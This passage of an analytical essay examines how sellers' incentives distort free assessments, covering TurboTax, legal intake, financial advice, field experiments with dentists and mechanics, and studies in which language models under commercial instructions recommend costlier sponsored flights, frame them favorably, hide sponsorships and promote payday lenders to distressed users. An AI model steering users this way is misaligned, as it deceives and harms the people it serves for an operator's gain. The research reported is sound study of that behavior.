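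The published examples show only mild steering toward paid services. In one screenshot, the app shows an estimated refund of $3,445 and options to see ways to file or view details, but no expert appears at that point. CPA Practice Advisor's *Intuit Reaches Multiyear Deal with OpenAI to Bring Its Roster of Apps* describes a newly married couple with an income of about $175,000 who have bought a house and ask how large their refund will be. The app gives them an amount and lists more ways to save tax. Having a mortgage has disqualified people from the Free Edition, so a couple like this could get a free estimate and then find that they have to pay to file.

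The known payments go from Intuit to OpenAI, under an agreement worth more than $100 million that covers Intuit's use of OpenAI's models. CPA Practice Advisor reported that amount as annual, but OpenAI's announcement gives no period. Neither company's announcement mentions a fee for each expert session booked through ChatGPT. If there is no such fee, OpenAI has an interest in keeping a large customer happy but gains nothing directly from an additional booking, much like Google with Zocdoc's doctors.

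Fortune (2026) reported in February that Intuit also has a partnership with Anthropic to develop custom agents, though it plans to build the agents for core work such as tax into its own platform. In August Intuit described a tax assistant that would work directly on the return and hand the user over to an expert "with full context". The expert would start with the whole file, which saves time for both the expert and the user. The assistant would also have access to the user's income, refund size and every question the user had hesitated over. Those facts help predict both who needs an expert and who will pay for one.

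### Tests of the answers and of the upgrade

In 2024, a Washington Post columnist named Fowler put tax questions to the chatbots in TurboTax and its main rival, H&R Block, and found that their answers were often wrong. The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants, reports that Intuit, which makes TurboTax, then changed where its chatbot looked for answers. In a second round of tests, the chatbot gave many more correct answers, but a quarter of its answers were still irrelevant. Models have improved so much since then that these error rates are out of date.

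In its response, Intuit told Thomson Reuters that it had improved the chatbot and that customers who needed more help could connect directly with TurboTax's experts. A poor free answer can therefore lead to a sale. An operator could benefit from this without altering a referral threshold, simply by being slow to improve the free tool, at the risk that users would take their questions to another chatbot.

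In February 2026, Robison told Money (2026) that Intuit had tested leading AI models extensively and found them not yet reliable enough for tax preparation. Intuit sells the alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) gives a similar warning about complex questions, and it comes from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the US tax agency that has nothing to sell. Six months after Robison's comments, Intuit said it expected to offer a completely AI-based experience for the vast majority of tax situations. However, its February objection was to general models, and it plans to keep experts available.

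The Post tested whether the chatbots answered tax questions correctly, not whether they recommended an expert to the right people. That would be easier to test in tax than in medicine, because much of the benefit has a dollar amount. If a customer's own draft shows a refund of $1,800 and the expert's version shows $1,950, the expert found $150, which the customer can compare with the fee. Intuit presumably has both versions for many people who upgraded partway through. The change in refund wouldn't capture the whole benefit, since an expert who removes a false deduction lowers the refund but may save the customer from a penalty.

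### The "free" cases against TurboTax and H&R Block

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Intuit in 2022 over advertisements for "free" TurboTax. The FTC alleged that many users didn't learn they would have to pay until they had gathered and entered their financial information. The complaint didn't concern the advice to hire an expert.

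Kelley Drye's *FTC to Intuit*, a law firm's summary of the complaint, describes alleged pop-ups, called "Hard Stops", in which Intuit told people with certain kinds of income that they needed a paid version to report it accurately. Taken literally, the message described a limit of the free software, but someone nervous about taxes could easily have read it as a warning that their return was difficult. The timing also matters, because someone who has spent an hour typing in figures will pay more to avoid starting again elsewhere than they would have paid at the start.

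An FTC administrative judge concluded that the advertisements were likely to mislead a significant minority of consumers, and in January 2024 the commissioners agreed. Their order barred Intuit for 20 years from calling any product free unless it met detailed conditions. On March 20, 2026, a federal appeals court vacated the order and returned the case to the FTC, so the agency's findings have no legal force. The court held that the Constitution requires a court, not the agency's own judge, to decide claims of deceptive advertising. It also called the order "remarkably broad", but it didn't decide whether the advertisements had deceived anyone, and no court has rejected the FTC's findings on the facts.

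The H&R Block case concerned customers who were already using a more expensive product than they needed. According to the FTC, the company made them contact customer service to switch to a cheaper version, and deleted the information they had entered. H&R Block agreed to pay $7 million. According to Orrick (2025), the settlement required the company to let customers downgrade through a chatbot or another automated method by February 2025 and, by the 2026 filing season, to keep their data when they downgraded.

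An operator could put the same obstacles in the way of users who want to leave human help. Suppose a tool sends 100 people to an expert, and 40 of them realize within a few minutes that they could manage alone. If one click takes them back to their own draft, the mistaken referral does them little harm. If they have to phone someone and re-enter everything, many will pay for the expert, even though the referral threshold, the stated chances and the wording are the same.

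### Legal intake and the contingency fee

Some law firms give free case evaluations online, by form or chatbot. Morgan & Morgan, a large US injury firm, offers one and charges a contingency fee, which is a share of the money if the client wins and nothing otherwise. The firm bears the cost of a failed case, so it has good reason to turn away hopeless claims, and more reason than an hourly lawyer has. This is the best argument for trusting a contingency firm's screening.

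But the screening selects claims that will be profitable for the firm, and some of the people it turns away need a lawyer. Suppose a firm takes one-third of what it wins. A tenant has an 80% chance of recovering a $900 deposit, so the firm's expected fee is $240, and it would decline the case if the work cost $1,500. A driver has a 20% chance of winning $150,000 after a crash, so the expected fee is $10,000, and the firm would take the case if the work cost $6,000. A bot trained on which inquiries the firm accepted would learn to rank the driver higher, although the tenant has the stronger claim.

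Contingency fees can also cause over-referral. If an insurer would pay someone $9,000 after a polite letter, and a lawyer could get $12,000 for a one-third fee, hiring the lawyer earns the firm $4,000 and leaves the client with $8,000. The claim succeeded, so the client will probably never learn that the letter would have left them with more.

The bot's wording may matter more when it rejects the tenant than when it accepts. A firm that turns down the tenant could explain that the claim looks sound but is too small for its fee, and suggest small claims court. If it says only that it can't help, the tenant may conclude that there is no case and let the deadline pass. The firm loses nothing by giving the shorter reply, and a lawyer might even prefer it because it avoids advising someone who isn't a client.

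LegalMatch, a matching service, lets people describe a legal problem for free and makes its money from lawyers who want clients. Those lawyers pay whether or not the client wins, subject to bar rules on paying for referrals. They would stop paying if they kept receiving hopeless claims, so the service has some reason to screen for merit, but it has no such reason to find help for a tenant whose claim few lawyers want.

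LegalZoom sells legal documents and plans that include consultations with independent lawyers. Its revenue hardly depends on a client's chance of winning money. Someone who has just completed a simple will can stop there or pay for a lawyer's advice, so the company earns more when more people doubt what they have written. A tool on such a site would therefore tend to send too many people with simple documents to lawyers, whereas a contingency firm's bot would tend to turn away people with small claims. The fee terms create these incentives, but they don't show how any particular bot behaves.

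Legal aid offices are a useful comparison because they don't sell their services. In the United States, they generally give free help to people below an income limit, and they have too few lawyers for everyone who qualifies. Their intake staff or software must also turn people away, but they can rank cases by what the person stands to lose and whether a lawyer would change the result. A family facing eviction could come first, even though a contingency firm would have no reason to take the case because there is no money to win. Legal aid offices still have an incentive to refer too few people to a lawyer, since every case they accept uses scarce staff time. They may send someone away with a leaflet who needs a lawyer as badly as that family does.

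DoNotPay advertised its subscription software as a "robot lawyer", so its incentive was the reverse of the usual one: to sell users software instead of sending them to a lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. The agency's final order in 2025 prohibited DoNotPay from advertising, without sufficient evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. To make that claim again, the company would in practice have to compare the service's work with that of lawyers. The restriction applies to claims of equal performance, so it doesn't require the company to test how well the chatbot recognizes that a user needs a lawyer.

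### Financial dashboards and advisers

A company that offers a free financial dashboard can see what a customer is worth before giving any advice. Empower, a US retirement company, lets people link their bank and investment accounts to see their savings and spending in one place, and it sells investment management to people with larger portfolios. Betterment, which invests clients' money automatically, sells access to human planners at a higher price. These companies earn more when a client buys advice, whereas Schwab's robo-adviser earned its income from clients' cash.

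Suppose an adviser charges 0.9% of a client's investments each year. A client with $500,000 brings in $4,500, and one with $20,000 brings in $180, about enough for an hour of the adviser's time. A company that chooses whom to call by account balance will call only the first. If the second client also owes $15,000 on credit cards at 24% interest, that client probably needs advice more urgently, but paying off the debt would leave only $5,000 to manage. The dashboard shows both the investments and the debt, so a company that calls only the wealthy client can't plausibly blame missing information.

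The fee can also affect the advice after the call. If the wealthier client asks whether to use $100,000 to pay off a mortgage, an adviser who says yes loses $900 a year in fees. The human adviser has this conflict, as in the mystery-shopper studies of financial advice, but the software that arranges the calls could influence the client beforehand by presenting the mortgage as cheap money and the investments as an opportunity.

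OpenAI now has its own dashboard. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and other money matters, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). US users on the Pro plan have been able to link their accounts since May, and Plus users gained access in June. ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and debts. OpenAI says a user "could" ask about the tax on a stock sale, get an estimate and schedule a session with one of Intuit's experts, but it gives no figures for how many people have done so.

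OpenAI's sample conversation about saving money contains no referral. ChatGPT reviews several months of spending and suggests cuts to restaurants, shopping, transportation, groceries and subscriptions that would together save roughly $700 a month. The sample shows that linked accounts can make free advice more specific and a paid adviser less necessary, although a company naturally chooses a flattering example.

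OpenAI doesn't show ads on the plans that now include the dashboard, but it wants to offer the dashboard to everyone eventually. Financial planners and brokerages can already apply to advertise in ChatGPT, so OpenAI will have to decide at that point whether their ads may appear beside a conversation about the user's actual bank balance.

OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to evaluate the dashboard's answers. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100 on a combination of quality and accuracy. OpenAI doesn't separately report how well the model judges when someone needs a professional. The model could get the tax on a stock sale right and still send the user to an expert for a return they could have filed alone.

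## Field experiments with human professionals who diagnose and sell

Studies of AI assessments have varied the cases, prompts and models, but not what the operator earns. Economists have come closer to varying earnings in experiments with human professionals. They send a trained tester with a known problem to dozens of dentists, garages or financial advisers, who both judge what the customer needs and earn money by supplying it. Because the researchers know the true need in advance, they can count unnecessary sales directly, which is hard to do from bills or insurance records.

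### One patient, 180 dentists

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a man in his twenties to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich in 2016. He had a small spot of decay that had not gone deeper than the enamel. He showed each dentist the same X-ray and asked for a check-up. Under Swiss guidelines, dentists should leave such a spot alone, and four dentists advising the researchers independently agreed that it needed only brushing and another look in a year. Swiss adults pay for most of their dental care themselves, and most of the dentists he visited owned their practices, so they kept the earnings from any filling.

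Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Each of them proposed between one and six fillings, with an average estimate of 535 Swiss francs (about $550), and together they chose at least 13 different teeth. The patient also had two even smaller spots and a harmless shadow under an old filling, which could explain some of the disagreement. But if the dentists had only been stricter than the guidelines, they should have chosen the same few teeth.

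Some of the fifty dentists who recommended a filling may honestly have misread the X-ray. The advising dentists thought the case left hardly any room for error, though Gottschalk and colleagues don't rule error out. Their best evidence against it is that recommendations varied with the man's clothes. When he came in cheap clothes with an old backpack and didn't mention any other source of advice, 17 of 45 dentists recommended a filling. When he wore a good suit and an expensive watch, 9 of 45 did. A dentist who misreads X-rays would misread them however the patient dressed. Still, 45 visits per group is not many, and the researchers had no firm explanation for why dentists recommended fillings more often to the apparently poorer patient.

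### Garages and taxis

Honest error is a bigger problem in car repair. The economist Henry Schneider took a car with three prearranged defects (a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing taillight) to 91 garages. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, report that mechanics recommended completely unnecessary repairs in about 30% of cases and missed at least one of the real defects in about 80%. A mechanic who only wanted to maximize sales would have found the missing taillight, because real defects are the easiest to sell. Much of the waste therefore probably came from poor inspection.

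Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) studied taxi drivers in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* because drivers seldom take detours through incompetence. Three testers at a time took taxis in Athens from the same stand to the same destination, a minute or two apart, with hidden GPS recorders. One just named the destination in Greek. Another added, in Greek, that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. Over 348 rides, drivers took longer detours with the two who said they didn't know the city than with the apparent local. Fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so only the English speaker seemed not to know them. Drivers overcharged him on 23% of rides, and the Greek speakers on 6%.

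These drivers kept every extra euro and were unlikely to see the passenger again, yet they charged the uninformed foreigner correctly on 77% of rides. They cheated a good deal, but far less than a model of purely selfish sellers predicts.

### What made overselling more or less common

Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to recommend an unnecessary filling. Those who recommended one could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. Each extra day of waiting was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in the chance of an unnecessary recommendation. This fits the theory that sellers recommend unnecessary work when they have spare capacity. However, waiting times weren't randomly assigned, and a less skilled dentist might both have more free appointments and misread more X-rays.

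The practice's price level made no detectable difference. This is somewhat at odds with the threshold formula, in which a larger margin leads to more referrals. Gottschalk and colleagues' explanation is that a dentist with a free hour gains from any profitable filling, whatever the margin. Prices also varied too little between practices to test the formula well.

The number of dentists nearby didn't matter in Zurich either. Competition did seem to help in Germany, where Rasch and Waibel studied 134 garages and found that 4.5% charged for a repair they hadn't done. Garages with many rivals within ten kilometers did this less often. Garages in financial trouble and those close to a highway exit, where many customers are passing through, did it more often.

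**Customers' knowledge** helped only when it was the right kind. In Chinese hospitals where doctors profited from the drugs they prescribed, students described flu-like symptoms, and some showed the doctor that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics. That cut the share who got an antibiotic from 64% to 39%, according to Gottschalk and colleagues' summary of the work. In Gottschalk and colleagues' own experiment, a patient told half of the dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions. This made almost no difference, with 27% of those dentists recommending a filling, compared with 29% of the rest. Patients can learn for themselves that antibiotics don't cure flu, but they have to trust a dentist about whether a particular shadow on an X-ray needs drilling.

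Customers who guess the fault wrongly can end up paying more. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, sent identical laptops with loose memory modules to German repair shops, which only had to push the modules back in. Shops charged €38 on average when the customer offered no diagnosis and €45 when the customer correctly suspected the memory, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the customer wrongly suspected the main board, the average was €67, excluding one bill of €450. In a later survey, 28 of 30 shops said the fault was easy to diagnose, so the wrong guess shouldn't have created much extra work.

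The customers' guesses came from a website that lists both causes for the same beeps, so a real customer could not have known which guess was safe to mention. Free AI assessments produce many guesses of this kind. If professionals in other fields behave like these shops, a user who takes a mistaken result to a doctor or mechanic could pay more because of it, even when the assessment's operator earns nothing from the visit.

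Sellers also charge more when someone else is paying. In an Austrian study that Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, repair shops charged €70 on average to fix a computer, but €129 when the customer mentioned needing the bill for an insurer. Shops made needless repairs only when the customer mentioned insurance. These repairs accounted for about a third of the increase, and inflated working hours accounted for most of the rest.

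The evidence on wealth is mixed. In the 2011 working paper on Athens taxis, based on 174 rides, passengers in suits seemed to get longer detours. The effect disappeared in the published version, which had twice as many rides. In Zurich, wearing a suit appeared to protect the patient from overtreatment.

### Doctors who profit from what they prescribe

Someone who diagnoses a problem but has no stake in the treatment should have no motive to oversell it. An experiment by the economist Lu, also in Chinese hospitals, tested this almost directly. Lu randomly told doctors either that the patient would buy the drugs from them or that the patient would buy elsewhere, and also varied whether the patient had insurance. Doctors who expected a share of the spending wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones, while doctors who expected no share treated the two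 groups alike. Only the doctors' expected income differed between these two results, so caution, poor training or sicker patients can't easily explain the gap.

Records from Japan, where some doctors are allowed to sell the drugs they prescribe, show a similar pattern. Those doctors' choices followed the markups on the drugs, while the choices of doctors who could only prescribe did not. The doctors who sold drugs still gave up some profit to save their patients money.

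Amazon employs the clinicians at One Medical and owns a pharmacy that can fill their prescriptions, so the company can profit from what they prescribe, as Japanese doctors who sell drugs can. Whether the clinicians themselves also profit depends on how Amazon pays them.

A good deal of unnecessary care occurs without a sales motive, as it did with the AI models that had nothing to sell. In a large study in India, testers described the symptoms of one of three diseases, and 70% of providers gave an unnecessary treatment. The rate was high in public clinics as well as private ones. Doctors who worked in both did better on every measure of quality in their private practices, where they had more to gain from a satisfied patient.

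### Financial advisers who agree with the client

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained testers show US financial advisers different portfolios. One was built by chasing recent returns, a mistake that benefits advisers financially. Others, such as a portfolio of very low-fee index funds, left advisers with less to gain. Advisers often reinforced mistakes that benefited them and encouraged testers to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees on testers who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio, much like the dental patient who needed no treatment.

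The testers did not vary how the advisers earned money, so some advisers may have sincerely believed in active funds, though that wouldn't help the client much. Schoar said in a statement to Congress that poorly informed customers can make it hard for honest advisers to compete, since less scrupulous ones lure customers away with exaggerated claims.

This result is more relevant to wording than the dental result is. An adviser who agrees with a client's mistaken belief doesn't have to invent a problem, because the client already believes there is one. Many users of a free assessment are already worried, and an assistant that goes along with their worry could sell visits in much the same way.

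### Second opinions, ratings and repeat custom

Telling a seller about a second opinion seems to achieve little. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite a German study in which customers told computer repair shops they had already been to another expert, and neither prices nor the success rate improved. The shops may have assumed that these customers were tired of searching and ready to accept the next offer.

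Actually getting a second opinion is more useful. If a Zurich dentist recommends needless treatment, there is a 72% chance that another dentist, picked at random, will disagree. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, when a check-up costs about 93 francs, a second visit is worthwhile for a patient whose chance of needing a filling was below 47% to begin with. If the time and trouble cost another 50 francs, the limit falls to 32%.

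Online ratings were more helpful than one would expect for a service that customers can't judge. Kerschbamer and colleagues took the same kind of laptop to 58 shops in Berlin. For an identical repair, the worse-rated half charged an average of €60 and the better-rated half €43. Ratings depended most on friendliness and whether the repair worked, so friendly shops were apparently also the more honest ones. The pattern reversed for reviews that the rating site Yelp considered unreliable, and shops with more positive ones charged more. Friendliness probably won't be a useful clue with chatbots, because a language model is polite to everyone, whatever its referral threshold.

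Schneider found that the prospect of repeat business did little to improve mechanics' service. He presented himself at some garages as a new neighbor looking for a regular mechanic and at others as a man about to move away. As the neighbor, he paid a lower diagnosis fee ($38 against $60) but got no better diagnosis and no fewer needless repairs.

California's vehicle emission inspections are the main contrary case. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, which gives inspectors a strong reason not to invent faults. But drivers can see whether their car passed, and they presumably resent a deserved fail too. The same pressure on a health chatbot would push it to reassure users, including those who ought to see a doctor.

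### From many sellers to one policy

None of these studies shows what any particular AI system does. A chatbot doesn't itself gain from filling empty appointments or collecting fees. Its operator may, but those incentives can affect the advice only through something the operator does, such as setting a threshold, writing a prompt or choosing what to reward in training. The 28% from Zurich therefore doesn't estimate how often an AI assessment over-refers. It does show that a license, a written guideline and seeing the patient in person were not enough to prevent needless recommendations, so an operator's good standing shouldn't be taken as proof that its AI doesn't over-refer.

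Software would also distribute the errors differently. If a million people with the same spot of decay each went to a random Zurich dentist, about 280,000 would hear that they needed a filling. If they all used one AI system, the number could be close to zero or close to a million, depending on whether the case fell above the system's threshold for recommending a filling. Language models would make the result somewhat less extreme, since they don't always give the same advice for the same case. Asking a second dentist exposes most bad advice from the first, but asking the same AI system again would expose little if it gives nearly everyone the same answer. A different company's chatbot would be a better check, unless its developer had trained it on similar data or for a similar purpose.

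Human sellers also differ in how much they care about their customers' interests. Suppose a dentist would keep 200 francs from a useless 535-franc filling. The dentist would find it worth recommending only if they valued a franc of the patient's money at less than 0.37 of a franc of their own. Some of the 180 dentists presumably valued it at less than that, and most at more. In one laboratory experiment that Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, fewer than a quarter of 128 participants acted purely for their own profit. With software, the operator sets one such weight for all users, or builds in a set of weights, so the weighting doesn't depend on the scruples of individual sellers.

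Companies can also steer human experts centrally, though less completely. Jackson and Schneider (2013), in *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships*, studied a car repair firm that gave its mechanics detailed checklists and monitored whether they used them. Revenue was 20% higher. The checklists may well have helped drivers, since the garages in Schneider's own study missed so many real defects, but revenue would also have risen if the mechanics had simply sold more. Cerebral's clinicians, however, resisted a prescribing target. An operator can impose a rule on software, good or bad, without meeting that resistance. Even a good rule can fail with human professionals, as in Zurich, where 60% of the practices did not display their price level although regulations required it.

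A single policy can treat people differently. The Athens drivers could judge passengers by little more than their language, clothes and opening words. An AI assessment may have access to a user's insurance, income and earlier questions, and a system that learns from bookings could learn which users accept a referral most readily, even if no one at the company designed it to.

Software is much easier to test than human professionals. Gottschalk and colleagues sent more than 6,000 emails to help find their test patient and paid 16,671 francs in diagnosis fees. He saw each dentist only once, so they never learned whether the same dentist would have treated him differently in a suit than with a backpack. They also couldn't study missed treatment, because that would have meant leaving a sick person untreated. A tester can give an AI system the same case a thousand times, change one detail, and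 include heart attacks without endangering anyone. The operator can also replay real conversations from its logs under an older or neutral setting, though outsiders seldom see those logs and the company may change the system the next day. Researchers with access to a model can also tell it in one sentence who profits from its advice, as Lu did with the doctors.

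## Experiments on language models given a commercial interest

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as the assistant of a flight-booking site and recorded what they recommended to users. Each model received a commercial instruction, which is text in which the operator asks a language model to favor a paying party. Here, Wu and colleagues asked the models to prioritize airlines that paid the site a commission, but worded this as a suggestion so that a model could put the user first without disobeying.

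A month later, Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the tests with the same prompts on twelve models (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). Ten were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

### Two flights and one commission

In the first test, a user asked for a flight and the model chose between two with comparable schedules. The paying airline's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $700. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Wu and colleagues' main results include no runs without the commercial instruction, but that matters little here, since an assistant has no other obvious reason to recommend paying double for a similar trip.

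The result held up in the replication. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight in 47% of trials on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%. GPT-3.5 recommended it in 61% of trials and GPT-4o in 45%.

To find out what moved the models, Wu and colleagues told them how much the site would earn (1%, 10% or 20% of the fare) and how much money the user had (between $400 and $200,000). They then fitted the recommendations to a formula. It gives the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight, meaning the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends it divided by the chance that it doesn't:

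a + b × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) / user's wealth + g × commission rate × sponsored fare.

The term a is the model's general leaning toward the sponsored flight, b is the weight on the user's loss, and g is the weight on the site's commission. Suppose the fares are $1,350 and $600. The extra $750 is three-quarters of a user's wealth if they have $1,000, but less than half a percent if they have $200,000. The commission ranges from $13.50 to $270.

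Most models leaned toward the sponsored flight from the start and took some account of the user's wealth, but they responded much less consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues found the same with GPT-3.5. When the user's wealth rose from $500 to $200,000, the share of sponsored recommendations rose by about 80 percentage points, while changing the commission never shifted it by more than six points.

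GPT-3.5 favored a booking site that earned a 1% commission nearly as much as one that earned 20%. In the economic models, a larger margin has a larger effect. The difference is presumably because a language model doesn't keep the commission. If assessments behave the same way, the wording of a clinic's instruction could matter more than the price of its visits. However, some of the models already recommended the sponsored flight almost every time, so they may have had no room to favor it more.

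Maier and colleagues consider the close match between their value of a for GPT-3.5 (0.81) and the original (0.86) an important confirmation. The two numbers may not be comparable, because 0.81 is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%, while the original values look more like probabilities. The original values all lie between 0 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Opus has a value of zero. In log-odds, zero would mean recommending the sponsored flight half the time, but Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it much less often than most models did. The similar pattern of results across two different sets of models is better evidence that the finding is real.

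### Different advice for richer users

In the main test, the models had to infer the user's wealth from details such as occupation. On average, they recommended the expensive flight in 64.1% of trials with an apparently well-off user and 48.6% of trials with an apparently poor one. The gap was 57 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 62 for DeepSeek-R1. In the replication, all ten open-weight models favored the sponsored flight more often for the well-off user, though the difference was statistically significant for only three.

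A charitable explanation is that the models may have recommended the expensive ticket more often to rich travelers because an extra $750 hurts them less, which would matter to a model weighing the site's interest against the user's. Rich travelers still get nothing for the extra money, and the models did not reliably spare poorer users the higher fare. When users had too little money for either flight, the models still recommended the expensive one in 31.5% of trials on average. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning did so in 93.3% of trials with apparently poor users.

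Step-by-step reasoning before the answer didn't generally protect users from sponsored recommendations. It raised the rate for well-off users by 17.5 points on average and lowered it for poorer users by 9 points, though the second change was smaller than the margin of error. The effect of model size varied by family. Larger Claude and Gemini models treated users better than smaller ones did, and larger GPT models treated them slightly better, while larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models favored the sponsor more.

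A tax or investment assistant often knows a user's income exactly, so it wouldn't have to guess it from an occupation. In the flight tests, nobody had told the models to charge richer people more. If a free assessment had a similar tendency, it would over-refer richer users more often, and they are the clients an operator most wants.

### Users who had already chosen

In another test, the user named a flight from an airline that paid no commission and asked the model to book it. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored alternative and how it described that flight. GPT-4o graded the descriptions. The ranges in the table cover users who seemed rich and users who seemed poor and, where Wu and colleagues tested both, answers with and without step-by-step reasoning.

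| Model | Recommended the expensive flight (first test) | Brought it up unasked (second test) | Described it more favorably, once brought up | Didn't disclose the sponsorship, once brought up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

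Wu and colleagues report in their text that Claude brought up the sponsored flight 28% to 50% of the time, but their table gives higher figures, so that entry is uncertain.

Mentioning an alternative isn't always a disservice, since a traveler might be glad to hear of a better connection. But Grok described the sponsored flight as the better one almost every time. An honest assistant should have done so at most half the time, because the sponsored flight cost far more and Wu and colleagues assigned the sponsorships at random.

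Claude almost never praised the sponsored flight more highly, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. It would have ranked best in a test of slanted language alone and worst in a test of disclosure alone. On average, the models omitted the sponsorship from 65% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, and omitted the price from 21%.

Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about fares, durations or stopovers, and a fact-checker would have found nothing to correct in most of the answers. The models influenced the user through what they mentioned, praised and left out, which combines framing, in the sense used here, with some plain omission.

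### A paid service for a problem already solved

The test closest to a free assessment involved homework. A user asked for help with a math problem from a standard collection that many current models solve almost perfectly. The commercial instruction encouraged the model to promote three study services (Chegg, PhotoMath and Brainly) when necessary for the user's benefit. Promoting them was never necessary, because the model could solve the problem itself.

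Every model solved the problem every time, so none withheld the answer to send the user to a sponsor. Many mentioned a sponsor anyway. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Step-by-step reasoning usually made promotion more common, raising the rate in Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13% to 74%.

A clinic could give its chatbot almost the same instruction, to offer a video visit whenever that would benefit the patient. This referral rule is reasonable on paper, but in the homework test several models broke a similar rule in a quarter to a half of their answers, even though the problem was already solved on the screen. The rule is much more open to interpretation when a patient has a sore throat, because nobody can be certain that a visit wouldn't help.

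The comparison also has limits in the other direction, because mentioning a paid service might harm a patient more than it would a student. A line about Chegg does a student very little harm, since one who has the full solution can ignore it and one who is stuck on a problem may well want more practice. But a patient who has just read that they can rest at home, and then sees an offer to see a doctor for $39, may start to wonder whether resting is safe.

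In the Maier and colleagues replication, the open-weight models promoted a study service in an average of 68% of their answers, with rates ranging from 1% for a small IBM model to 100% for two of Google's Gemma models. GPT-3.5 promoted one in 58% of its answers and GPT-4o in 4%.

The commercial models that Wu and colleagues tested have all been superseded. Maier and colleagues included open-weight models released as late as April 2026, so the behavior had not disappeared by then, but they did not retest Grok, Gemini, Claude or GPT-5.1. The 47%, 39%, 25% and zero therefore describe those older models and are a poor guide to what a service built on a current model would do.

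### Loans for people in financial trouble

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models would promote a harmful service. The user described serious money problems and asked for advice, and the commercial instruction named payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Again, the model was supposed to promote them only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of its answers, while each of the other nine models did so in at least 60%.

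GPT-5.1 never promoted a study service to a student who didn't need one, but it usually recommended a predatory lender to a person in distress. Claude did roughly the opposite, promoting an unneeded study service in a quarter of its answers and almost never recommending a predatory loan. A model's restraint in one field is evidently a poor predictor of its behavior in another. These results can't establish how often either model would promote an unnecessary visit to a doctor, which is rarely as harmful as a payday loan or as clearly unnecessary as help with a solved equation.

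The replication found even higher rates. The ten open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 answers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all 200 of theirs. Maier and colleagues counted promotions with an automatic search for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so an answer that warned against payday loans would have counted as promotion. They read 30 answers and concluded that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty answers are too few to show that, because even if none had been miscounted, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. The true figures are probably still high, but the method isn't precise enough to support "all 200".

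### Instructions that counter the bias

An operator can also tell a model to put users first. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, though often they didn't stop entirely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often whichever side the added instruction favored, even the company's. In the replication, the customer-first instruction reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

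So an operator can add a sentence about the user's best interests in good faith and still run a biased service. Only a test of the finished system would show whether the sentence worked.

Users could reduce sponsored recommendations by adding a short instruction to their message. Maier and colleagues tested four such additions, none longer than about thirty tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The most effective asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero on the two OpenAI models. Telling the model to ignore any instruction to favor sponsors reduced the open-weight rate to 3.7%, while asking it to act as an independent travel adviser reduced it only to 20.1%.

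Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving the model a clear criterion, although the paper's title attributes it mainly to the table. The prompt with the table also told the model how to choose. Another of the four additions, which asked for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and used no table, reduced the rate to 2.4%.

That limits how much the trick can help with a free assessment. A traveler knows that a $600 flight is better than a similar one for $1,350, and can say so. A patient who asked for the cheapest acceptable option would leave the system to judge whether resting at home is acceptable, and the operator's income might distort that judgment. A comparison table could still be useful if it listed the reasons for and against a visit, but Maier and colleagues tested only flights. The trick also depends on users knowing to ask.

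### Advertisements and marketing text in the model's input

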